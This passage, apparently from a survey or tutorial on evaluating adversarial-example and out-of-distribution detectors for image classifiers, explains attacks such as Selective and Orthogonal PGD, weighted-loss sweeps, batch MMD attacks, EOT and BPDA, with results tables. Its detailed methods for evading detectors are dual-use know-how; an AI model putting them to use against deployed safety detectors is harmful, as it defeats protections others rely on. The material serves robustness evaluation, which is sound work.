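where c balances the two terms and κ sets how far the target class must lead. A detector helps if it forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector network together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The extra logit is

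z_(N+1) = (D + 1) · max_i z_i,

where N is the number of ordinary classes and D is the detector's raw output, positive for a flagged image. If the largest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra logit is 12 and "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.2, the extra logit is 8 and the ordinary class wins. An existing attack on classifiers can then search for an image that the merged network assigns to the target class.

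The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that the fully informed attacker needed.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
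| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, people can begin to notice perturbations of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, even the perturbations of size 1.1 were invisible.

Results on MNIST often didn't carry over to CIFAR-10. The density detector flags images whose features have low density, meaning they lie far from those of the training data, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. Another detector relied on the last principal components, the directions in which images vary least. It worked on MNIST only because the pixels at the edges of the images are almost always black and typical attacks brighten them slightly.

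The dropout detector runs the classifier 30 times with different neurons switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first replaced D with this variation in the merged network, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They attributed the failure to the loss, in which no single value of c worked because the variation depends on probabilities that can differ by orders of magnitude. They then dropped the merged network and minimized the average loss of many copies of the classifier, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off. An image that all the copies assign to the target class shows little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

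Based on these tests, Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers test detectors with strong iterative attacks and show that an attacker who knows about the detector also fails. Developers should report how many altered images the detector catches when it flags 1% of clean ones, because accuracy alone is not very informative. They should also test on more than MNIST and release their code. The developers of seven of the ten detectors had not released theirs.

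### Why a weighted sum can stall

With a fixed perturbation budget, the usual approach is to run PGD on a single objective,

J(x) = L(x) − w · s(x),

where L is the classification loss, s the outlier score and w a weight. The attacker wants L to rise and s to fall, but the two goals can require opposite changes to the same pixel.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the attacker can change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. A wrong class leads the right one by m, and the outlier score exceeds the threshold by d:

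m = 2a + b − 1.5
d = 2a − b − 0.2

The attack succeeds when m is positive and d is negative. Raising b helps with both, but raising a helps against the classifier and hurts against the detector. With m as the loss and d as the score, the objective is

J = m − w · d = (2 − 2w) a + (1 + w) b + a constant.

The table shows where PGD ends if it starts from the unaltered image.

| Weight | Final (a, b) | m | d | Outcome |
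|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.8 | wrong label, flagged |
| Exactly 1 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.2 | right label, accepted |
| Above 1 | (−1, 1) | −2.5 | −3.2 | right label, accepted |

PGD fails at every weight, although the input (0.4, 1) would succeed, with m = 0.3 and d = −0.4. At a weight of exactly 1, the two slopes for a cancel, so that pixel never changes. At any other weight, PGD goes further than it needs to against one model and fails against the other, which Bryniarski and colleagues call "perturbation waste."

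Real networks aren't linear, so some weight often does work. But the right weight can differ between images and change during a run. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) describe the same conflict between the two gradients in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*.

### Selective and Orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid using the weight by working on one goal at a time. Their attack lowers the loss for a chosen target class until the classifier picks that class, whereas the version below accepts any wrong label.

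```
repeat N times:
    p ← gradient of L at z
    q ← gradient of s at z
    if the label at z is still correct:
        Selective:   step ← p
        Orthogonal:  step ← p − (p·q / ‖q‖²) q
    else:
        Selective:   step ← −q
        Orthogonal:  step ← −(q − (p·q / ‖p‖²) p)
    move z along step, then project it back within the budget
```

**Selective PGD** attacks the classifier until the label is wrong, then lowers the outlier score. If the label becomes correct again, the attack returns to the classifier. In the two-pixel example with sign steps of 0.2, the first three steps reach (0.6, 0.6), where the label is wrong (m = 0.3) but the detector flags the image (d = 0.4). The attack succeeds at the fourth step, which lowers the score by reducing a and raising b to reach (0.4, 0.8). The label is still wrong (m = 0.1), and the detector no longer flags the image (d = −0.2).

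A fifth step would give (0.2, 1.0), where the label is correct again. The evaluator should therefore save every successful image instead of relying on the image from the last step.

**Orthogonal PGD** tries to prevent such setbacks. Before it takes a step against one model, it removes the part of the gradient that would change the other model's output. In the example, p = (2, 1) and q = (2, −1), so p·q = 3 and ‖q‖² = 5. The step against the classifier is

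(2, 1) − (3/5)(2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6).

Moving in this direction raises m and leaves d unchanged. The attack goes straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.8), and the detector would accept every image on the way.

Bryniarski and colleagues write the projection with its subscripts in the opposite order from the usual notation, so implementing it literally gives the wrong vector. Taking the sign of the step after the projection can also undo the projection's effect. Here it would turn (0.8, 1.6) into (1, 1), which raises the outlier score.

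Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four defenses that nobody had broken before:

- Honeypot plants patterns in the classifier during training, which lure attacks into perturbations that the detector can recognize.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed copy of the image.
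- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. The table gives joint success rates at ε = 0.01, with a random target class for each image.

| Defense | Developers' own test | Selective, 5% false alarms | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
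| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

At the more common budget of 8/255, Orthogonal PGD succeeded on every image against all four defenses, with the detectors set to a 5% false alarm rate. The developers of Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the altered images got past their detectors. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the published detector's ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network trained on the same kind of features.

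Neither attack was always stronger. Selective PGD did more than twice as well against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, while Orthogonal PGD did better against Honeypot. The difference may arise because the orthogonal step shrinks to almost nothing when the two gradients are nearly parallel, whereas the selective step keeps its full length. An evaluator should run both attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, since another defense may need a different attack.

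Lapid and colleagues use both attacks in RADAR, a method that trains the detector to flag images optimized against both models and leaves the classifier unchanged. They define Selective PGD differently. Their loss adds the classifier and detector terms while the label is still correct and the detector still flags the image, so the gradients can conflict again. "Selective PGD" may therefore refer to different attacks in different papers.

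### Sweeping the weight

Evaluators still use weighted sums, and a recent test shows how much the weight matters. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an ordinary classifier: the energy of its logits, how easily its answer would change, and how much its probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard first tested the detector with ten attacks that did not target it. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 methods on each of four ImageNet networks, though the values were only 62% to 72%.

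They then attacked the classifier and TriScore together, using 40 steps of PGD at 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. They scaled the two gradients to the same length before adding them, so that only the weight determined the balance between them. The table gives joint success at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Network | Weight 0 (classifier only) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
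|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | **96.0%** | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | **97.2%** | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | **86.5%** | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | **99.3%** | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

On Swin-T, attacking only the classifier succeeds on one image in six, while attacking with the best weight succeeds on almost all of them. An evaluator who attacked only the classifier, or who tried only a weight of 4, would think the system is robust. At a weight of 4, the attack fails because it has little effect on the classifier.

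The figures for a weight of 4 may not reflect successful attacks. Before any attack, the four networks already mislabelled about 24%, 15%, 20% and 19% of the images. If the sweep counted all 2,000 images, as it appears to, these errors account for nearly all of the last column. Gursoy and Mansard avoided this problem in a separate check at the best weights by counting only images that the classifier initially labelled correctly, and found joint success rates of 85.1% to 99.4%.

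The sharp drop between weights of 1 and 2 fits the two-pixel example. When two gradients of equal length push a pixel in opposite directions, the pixel moves in the direction of the one with the larger weight, so at weights above 1 the attack mostly follows the detector's gradient.

Even the best figures could be too low, because Gursoy and Mansard ran the attack only once per image and used an approximate gradient for one of the three signals. They conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it. The altered images also got past several simpler scores, including energy and the maximum softmax probability, at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those scores.

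In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) tried 12 weights from 0 to 10 against four detectors. He measured joint success at 10% false alarms, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly. On SVHN, the attack succeeded at most about 20% of the time against his own detector and almost always against the other three. On CIFAR-10, it defeated every detector he tested. The SVHN result is promising but not conclusive, because the attack ran for only 20 steps without restarts. Rojas notes that more steps or restarts might raise the success rate, but thinks they would take too much computation.

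Both sweeps report one success rate per weight. A stronger test counts an image as broken if *any* weight succeeds on it.

### What robust detection would imply

Flagging an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. A system that can reject inputs is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

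- It accepts the unaltered x and labels it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

Tramèr's theorem states that anyone with a classifier and detector that are jointly robust at distance ε can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as large a share of images. The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

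The new classifier works as follows on a possibly altered image x̂:

1. If the original system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust on a cat photograph at 8/255, and an attacker alters the photograph by up to 4/255. If the system accepts the altered image, its label is correct. If the system rejects it, the search covers all images within 4/255 of the altered image. These include the original photograph, which the system accepts, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Any image it finds is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original, so the system must label it "cat".

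The budget is halved because the attacker uses one half and the search uses the other. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat, since the detector also rejects unaltered images close to a class boundary.

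The theorem gives evaluators a way to check published claims. A detector's results imply a lower limit on the system's robust accuracy:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false-alarm rate + miss rate).

The joint success rate can replace the miss rate here, provided the attack finds the worst perturbations. One detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4.0. If those figures were right, the system would have a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which would imply that a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0 exists. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at that budget. The detector's developers had tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack was probably too weak.

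Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

The check can't prove a claim false, because the classifier in the theorem is far too slow to use. Its second step must search a huge number of images for one that a neural network accepts, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find it. A detector could therefore be robust without leading to a usable robust classifier. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation at test time, and that the limit seems to be training data, which the construction doesn't increase. A surprising detection claim therefore deserves as much scepticism as the classification claim it implies.

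Passing the check doesn't confirm a claim either. One of the two detectors that passed claimed 66% at 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that other researchers later showed the detector's evaluation was incomplete and designed an attack against it.

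The theorem doesn't cover outliers, because they have no correct class.

### Detectors that inspect groups of images

Some detectors classify a whole batch of inputs as natural or altered, so they can pick up a shift too slight to detect in any single image. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each of two groups with how similar they are across the groups. Kaya and colleagues found that one such detector caught ordinary PGD images on CIFAR-10 every time when given a batch of 30.

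The earlier rule that an attacker can perturb each image separately doesn't apply here, because the score depends on the whole batch. Kaya and colleagues' statistical indistinguishability attack therefore alters 250 images together. It minimizes

γ · Σ_i MMD_i(natural images, altered images) + Σ_j L(altered image j, target class j),

where MMD_i uses the features in layer i of the network. The first sum makes the altered batch resemble natural images in every layer, and the second gives each image its target label. PGD minimizes the total over 200 steps with ε = 0.03. Matching a single layer isn't enough: after an attack on layer 5, a detector that read layer 14 still caught every batch of 100.

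The weight γ controls the same trade-off as before. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network and batches of 300.

| γ | Images with the target label | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The detector is set to flag up to 5% of natural batches, so at γ = 32 it does little better than chance. It does better with more data, catching 78% of batches when it has 1,000 altered images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing. The attack is also weaker when the attacker must use a substitute network. When images made on one network are tried on another of the same design, only 46% keep their target label, and the best layer's detector catches 84% of batches of 100.

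The same attack works on detectors that score one image at a time, including out-of-distribution detectors. Kaya and colleagues used it on ReAct, which limits large activations before computing the energy score, with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers. Perturbing the SVHN images by at most 0.01 raised FPR95 from 19% to 95%, the level of random guessing.

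## Checking whether a failed attack shows a robust detector

If the AUROC stays high under attack, either no allowed perturbations lower it much or the attack failed to find the ones that do. A certified bound can rule out the second explanation, but few detectors have a useful bound. For the rest, the evaluator has to look for signs that the attack went wrong.

The evaluator should check inliers and outliers separately, because an attack can work on one group and fail on the other. For example, a two-sided attack should lower the AUROC of the invented detector with normally distributed scores to 7.9%. If the gradient is zero at every outlier, the attack moves only the inliers, and AUROC falls only to 76.0%. An evaluator who checked just the AUROC could conclude that the attack worked and the detector is fairly robust.

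### Six checks, from quick to slow

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the score at each step | it never moves | the gradient is exactly zero |
| | it jumps up and down | the steps are too long, or the detector is random |
| | it is still moving at the last step | the attack is too short |
| Add steps and restarts | AUROC keeps falling | the original run was too short or got stuck |
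| Raise ε to the full pixel range | AUROC stays well above 0% | the gradients are useless, or the code has an error |
| Compare PGD with FGSM | the single step does more damage | small steps get trapped near the original image |
| Try images made to fool other models | they do more damage than PGD | this detector's own gradients mislead the attack |
| Run Square Attack | it does more damage than PGD | as above |

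The plot takes almost no extra computation because PGD can record the score at every step. When the attack is working properly, the score moves quickly at first and then levels off. How soon it levels off depends on the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked three detectors with 1 to 100 steps. Ten steps were enough for HAT and OSAD, but the attack on their own detector, ATD, needed 50.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked HALO with between 5 and 120 steps, adjusting the step size to match. With both groups attacked, the average AUROC was 63.1% after 5 steps and 61.8% after both 40 and 120. More steps of the same attack would achieve little. But the AUROC also levels off when an attack is stuck, so the evaluator needs the other checks too.

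The check with a very large budget has a known result. At ε = 1, the attacker can change any image into any other, so every outlier can become a copy of the inlier with the lowest score. With 1,000 inliers, that brings AUROC down to 0.05% or less. Inliers can likewise all become copies of the highest-scoring outlier. If PGD leaves AUROC at 30%, it has failed to find perturbations that exist. The step size in this check has to grow with ε.

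PGD should also do at least as much damage as FGSM, since it searches the same set of images with more steps. When it does less, the detector's score may be rough near the original image, because PGD's short steps can get stuck in a narrow dip that FGSM's single long step jumps over.

The strength of a transferred attack depends on the source model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues made FGSM images on seven other detectors and tested ATD on them. With both groups attacked, ATD's AUROC was 86.5% on images from HAT and between 89.2% and 92.8% on images from the other six. HAT was probably the best source because ATD uses a HAT network to extract its features. PGD on ATD itself lowered the AUROC to 69.3%, further than any transferred attack did, so this check found no problem.

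Square Attack needs a small modification to target a detector. In the HALO tests, it kept a random perturbation to an inlier only if it made the class probabilities more even, and to an outlier only if it made them less even. The table compares this attack with PGD and with images made to fool ATD. The inliers come from CIFAR-10, and the AUROC without an attack is 85.7% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and 95.0% with SVHN.

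| Outliers | Attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 66.0% | 67.9% | 45.5% |
| | from ATD | 78.3% | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| | Square | 77.4% | 78.4% | 68.6% |
| SVHN | PGD | 78.6% | 81.7% | 57.5% |
| | from ATD | 90.6% | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| | Square | 88.9% | 89.7% | 80.8% |

PGD did the most damage in every case, on both inliers and outliers, as expected if HALO's gradients are usable. The evidence is limited because Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only one source model and ran Square Attack for 1,000 iterations, whereas AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries. A search without gradients is also slow in 3,072 dimensions, so its failure to beat PGD is much less informative than a success would be.

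### Why gradients mislead

A model masks its gradients if they don't usefully point towards the nearest damaging perturbations. This can happen by accident, and the model's developers may not notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguished three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative. A detector that rounds colour values before scoring them has this problem.
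- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the model adds random noise or randomly shifts or crops the image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, often after a long chain of computations such as an optimization loop inside the model.

Flat regions around outliers have the same effect as shattered gradients, but no single operation causes them, and the remedy is to start the attack from a better point. There are two standard remedies for random models and for operations without a derivative.

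### Averaging over randomness

Suppose a detector draws a random quantity r, such as noise, each time it scores an image. The attacker should then aim at the average score. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients, which the attacker estimates from M draws:

∇ E[s(x, r)] = E[∇s(x, r)] ≈ (1/M) Σ_m ∇s(x, r_m).

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and its success depends heavily on the number of draws. Suppose the average score has a slope of +0.005 or −0.005 at each colour value, and each single gradient adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A sign step moves a value in the right direction only if the estimated slope has the right sign.

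| Gradients averaged | Chance of the right sign | Average progress, relative to a perfect step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 25 | 69% | 38% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise, because each step uses a new draw. An attack with few steps and few draws will be weak no matter how vulnerable the detector is.

Randomness also affects which image the attack selects. If the attack keeps the image with the most damaging score from any step, it will often pick one whose score was partly due to favorable noise. The evaluator should score the selected image again with new noise and record that result.

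### Substituting a smooth function

Now suppose that the detector applies an operation g without a useful derivative and computes the score from the result, so that s(x) = u(g(x)). The attacker chooses a smooth function h that behaves much like g. The forward pass still uses g, but the backward pass uses the derivatives of h:

∇s(x) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ ∇u(z), with z = g(x),

where J_h is the matrix of derivatives of h. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If g rounds colour values, its output is close to its input, so h(x) = x is a natural choice. J_h is then the identity matrix, and the attacker simply uses the gradient at the rounded image.

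Some developers build a smooth substitute into the model themselves. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) runs a classifier twice. The first pass guesses the class, and the second uses mainly the neurons that matter for that class. A hard choice of class would block the gradient between the two passes, so the defense uses softmax(z/τ) instead, where z is the vector of logits and τ is a small number. But dividing by a very small τ makes the logits very large, and the gradient vanishes again. An attacker can get around this by using a larger τ in the backward pass.

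The attacker can also replace any part that obstructs gradients, using the replacement in both the forward and backward passes, then attack the modified model and try the resulting images on the original. This is a transfer attack from a very similar model.

### A classifier that looked robust

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, shows how much these remedies can change a result. This classifier receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. A function called CrossMax then combines the predictions by rescaling them and taking, for each class, the third-highest value among the layers.

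The defence seemed to have useful gradients. Its developers ran an attack aimed at "cat" from a blank image, with no limit on the perturbation, and it produced an image with cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, and the attack could evidently follow the gradients over long distances.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one of them towards a known adversarial example. The surface was full of spikes but became much smoother when they held the defense's random choices constant, so randomness was causing most of the spikes.

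They also tested the original attack, using a method by Zimmerman and colleagues. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image has a misclassified neighbour within the budget, then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images. The same method should work for detectors if the last layer is retrained so that every outlier has a neighbour the detector accepts.

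Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made with a plain mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, up to 100 gradients per step, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
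| Best of this attack and a similar one using APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps average out some of the noise. Replacing CrossMax gave the largest single gain on CIFAR-10. It also showed that CrossMax wasn't making the model robust, because the images made without CrossMax fooled the full model too. A sample of 100 images is small, but sampling error can't explain a drop from 62% to 11%.

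The attack itself can contain errors. Fort found a bug in the first version of this evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, and each one measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and wrote a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. This routine is also sensible for detectors, since the second script can check the budget, the pixel range and the score without relying on the attack code.

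### ROSS and the weaker adaptive attack

ROSS, the detector that scores many noisy copies of an image, raises the same question without a clear answer. Let m be the median of the copies' scores and d their median absolute deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Let t be the level that m stays below for 95% of inliers. With the sign converted so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

s = max(t, m) − max(0, t − m) · (1 + λ/d),

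where λ is 0.05 in the main tests. If m is above t, the score is just m. If m is below t, the image gets a bonus for stability. With t = 0.5 and m = 0.3, the score is 0.2 when d is 0.1 but −0.7 when d is 0.01. An attacker who wants an outlier accepted can therefore gain twice, by lowering the median and by making the copies agree.

The main tests in the ROSS paper don't attack this score. Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on the base score, the ordinary detection score that ROSS applies to each copy. One test used CIFAR-10 as inliers, a budget of 8/255 and the GEN score, which depends on how evenly the class probabilities are spread. The attack reduced the AUROC of plain GEN to 26.0% when it altered inliers and to 3.5% when it altered outliers. The AUROC of ROSS was 56.9% and 54.3% in the same two cases.

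The attack follows the gradient at the image itself, but ROSS scores only noisy copies of it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the attacker's budget. It moves each copy of a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, while the attacker can move the image by at most 1.74. The gradients at the noisy copies could therefore be quite different from the one the attack follows.

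Results for other noise levels fit this concern, though they don't prove it. The table gives the AUROC with only outliers attacked at 8/255.

| Noise | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 72.2 |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% | 45.7 |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% | 30.4 |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% | 8.4 |

The attack does less damage as the noise grows. More noise may make the score harder to change, or it may make the base gradient a worse guide to the score that ROSS computes.

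In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues report an attack on ROSS itself that averages gradients over the noise. It was weaker than PGD on the base score. At a budget of 4/255, it left the AUROC about 3 points higher and the FPR95 about 7 points lower. They explain that the base score gives a precise gradient, while averaging over random copies gives an unreliable estimate. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who report that averaging has no advantage over ordinary PGD unless the noise is at least 0.5. On this view, the base attack is already close to the best possible, and the main results stand.

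Alternatively, the adaptive attack may have been poorly optimized. An attacker with full knowledge of ROSS can always submit the images from the base attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the base attack. The 3-point gap therefore shows that this adaptive attack was weaker than the best one, but not by how much. The shortfall could be large. The gradient of a median comes from only the one or two copies in the middle, so code that differentiates ROSS directly would get no gradient from most of the copies. The test also used N = 5, where N elsewhere in the paper is the number of noisy copies, and the appendix doesn't give the number of steps or restarts.

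The classifier case makes this reading more credible. Averaging alone lowered the classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 5 points, but accuracy fell another 16 points when Zhang and colleagues added steps, used up to 100 gradients per step and changed the loss.

A better adaptive attack could show which of the two readings is right. It would start from the base attack's images and, at each step, average the base score's gradient over 1, 5, 25, 100 or 400 new noisy copies. A second version would also target the variation between copies. For each input, the evaluator would keep whichever image does best on the full ROSS score, then rescore it with new noise. If AUROC at 4/255 stays near the 72% left by the base attack, however many copies are used, Stoica and colleagues are probably right. If it keeps falling as the number of copies grows, their adaptive attack was too weak.

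Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks without gradients and found that these could not reliably worsen the ROSS score within 8/255. They don't name the attacks or give any figures, so this adds little evidence.

### A few-shot detector with mixed results

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) reports an adaptive attack that mostly worked as it should. The detector finds manufacturing defects using only a few normal images, four in the main tests. It computes features for each patch of a photograph with DINOv2, a large pretrained network, and measures how far they are from the features of the nearest patch in the normal images. The image score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

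The defence has two parts. One shifts the image by a few pixels in several random ways and takes the median distance for each patch. The other is a small network meant to restore attacked features to their clean values.

Khan and Krawczyk considered the true gradient too noisy because the nearest patch keeps changing during an attack. They trained a smooth substitute, a three-layer network that takes a patch's features and predicts the distance to the nearest patch. On the MVTec-AD dataset without the defence, PGD through this substitute lowered AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8%, so its gradients were clearly useful. They may be less accurate around defects, because the substitute was trained only on normal patches.

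The adaptive attack differentiates through the defence by averaging gradients over ten random shifts and using a smooth approximation of the shift. The next table compares it with FGSM and ordinary PGD at 8/255. "Localization" is per-region overlap, which measures how well the anomaly map covers the defects.

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | image AUROC | 97.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | **67.1%** |
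| | localization | 91.9% | 72.5% | **64.4%** | 64.9% |
| VisA | image AUROC | 89.5% | 73.3% | **61.8%** | 62.5% |
| | localization | 91.3% | 81.7% | **72.1%** | 79.1% |
| MPDD | image AUROC | 76.3% | 61.6% | 59.4% | **55.4%** |
| | localization | 84.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% | **52.1%** |

Measured by image AUROC, the adaptive attack was stronger than PGD by 9.1 points on MVTec-AD and 4.0 points on MPDD, but slightly weaker on VisA. The paper's text overstates some of its results. It calls the adaptive attack consistently the strongest on MVTec-AD, but PGD did slightly more damage to localization there. It also calls FGSM the weakest attack in every setting, but FGSM did more damage than PGD to localization on MPDD. That would be a warning sign if the difference were reliable, but it is only 1.9 points, and the PGD figure has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds.

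Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the defence doesn't rely on masked gradients. The MVTec-AD and MPDD results give this some support, since an attack with more information did more damage and detection still didn't collapse. The VisA results don't support it, because the adaptive attack was 7 points weaker than PGD on localization, the same symptom as in the ROSS test. Keeping, for each input, the more damaging image from the two attacks would give a fairer estimate on all three datasets.

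They also point out that AUROC falls gradually as the budget grows. At their largest budget, 16/255, AUROC was still 67.0% on MVTec-AD and 54.3% on VisA. But a weak attack can also produce a gradual decline, and the test would need much larger budgets to show whether the attack can bring AUROC close to zero.

They left out AutoAttack because it needs a classifier's logits, and argued that a version adapted to their substitute would add nothing. But Square Attack needs only the detector's final score, so they could have used it to test the defence without a substitute.

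### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

When an evaluator runs a detector in training mode, as with OpenGAN, images in the same batch can affect each other's scores. The usual cause is batch normalization. In training mode, a batch normalization layer subtracts the current batch's mean from each feature and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In test mode, it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from training.

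Suppose a feature equals 1 for inliers and 5 for outliers. In a batch of three inliers and one outlier, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the outlier's normalized feature is 1.73. In a batch of four outliers, it is 0. The same image can therefore get different scores depending on how the evaluator fills the batches.

If an image's score depends on the other images in its batch, an attack test can be unreliable, because an image that fooled the detector in one batch may not fool it in another. A simple check is to score the same images alone, in a mixed batch and in a batch from a single group. The scores should be identical apart from rounding.

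The leak did not protect OpenGAN. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both groups at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the feature-based version fell from 97.1% to 26.6%, and that of the pixel-based version fell from 81.8% to 0.0%.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge whether an attack was strong enough:

- the exact score that decides, which direction means "anomalous", and whether the network ran in test mode
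- the inlier and outlier sets, the number of images attacked in each, and any overlapping classes
- the norm, the budget in pixel units, and the largest perturbation measured in the saved images
- the attack's objective, step size, number of steps, starting points and restarts
- for a random detector, the number of gradients averaged per step and the number of new draws used for the final score
- any smooth substitute, and evidence that it follows the real operation
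- AUROC and error rates with inliers attacked, outliers attacked and both attacked
- the results of the six checks for each group, including the source models for transferred attacks and the number of queries for Square Attack
- the code and the attacked images, so that others can score them again

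## How detectors have fared under these attacks

Undefended detectors often score above 95% AUROC on clean images but fall to nearly zero when an attacker alters both inliers and outliers. The best defended detectors score roughly 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of 8/255, and usually much less when the inliers are more varied. These figures depend heavily on who ran the test and how.

### Detectors without a defence

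Near outliers resemble the inliers in style and differ only in content. For example, CIFAR-10 photographs are near outliers when the inliers come from CIFAR-100. People separate these two datasets with an AUROC of about 96%, and a large vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance reaches 98.0%. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) reports attacks on that detector and three others. Fort altered 128 of the outliers and left the inliers unchanged. Each attack took 30 sign steps of 0.0003, and he recorded the score when the largest pixel change in an image reached 1/255.

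| Score | Clean | Outliers attacked, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
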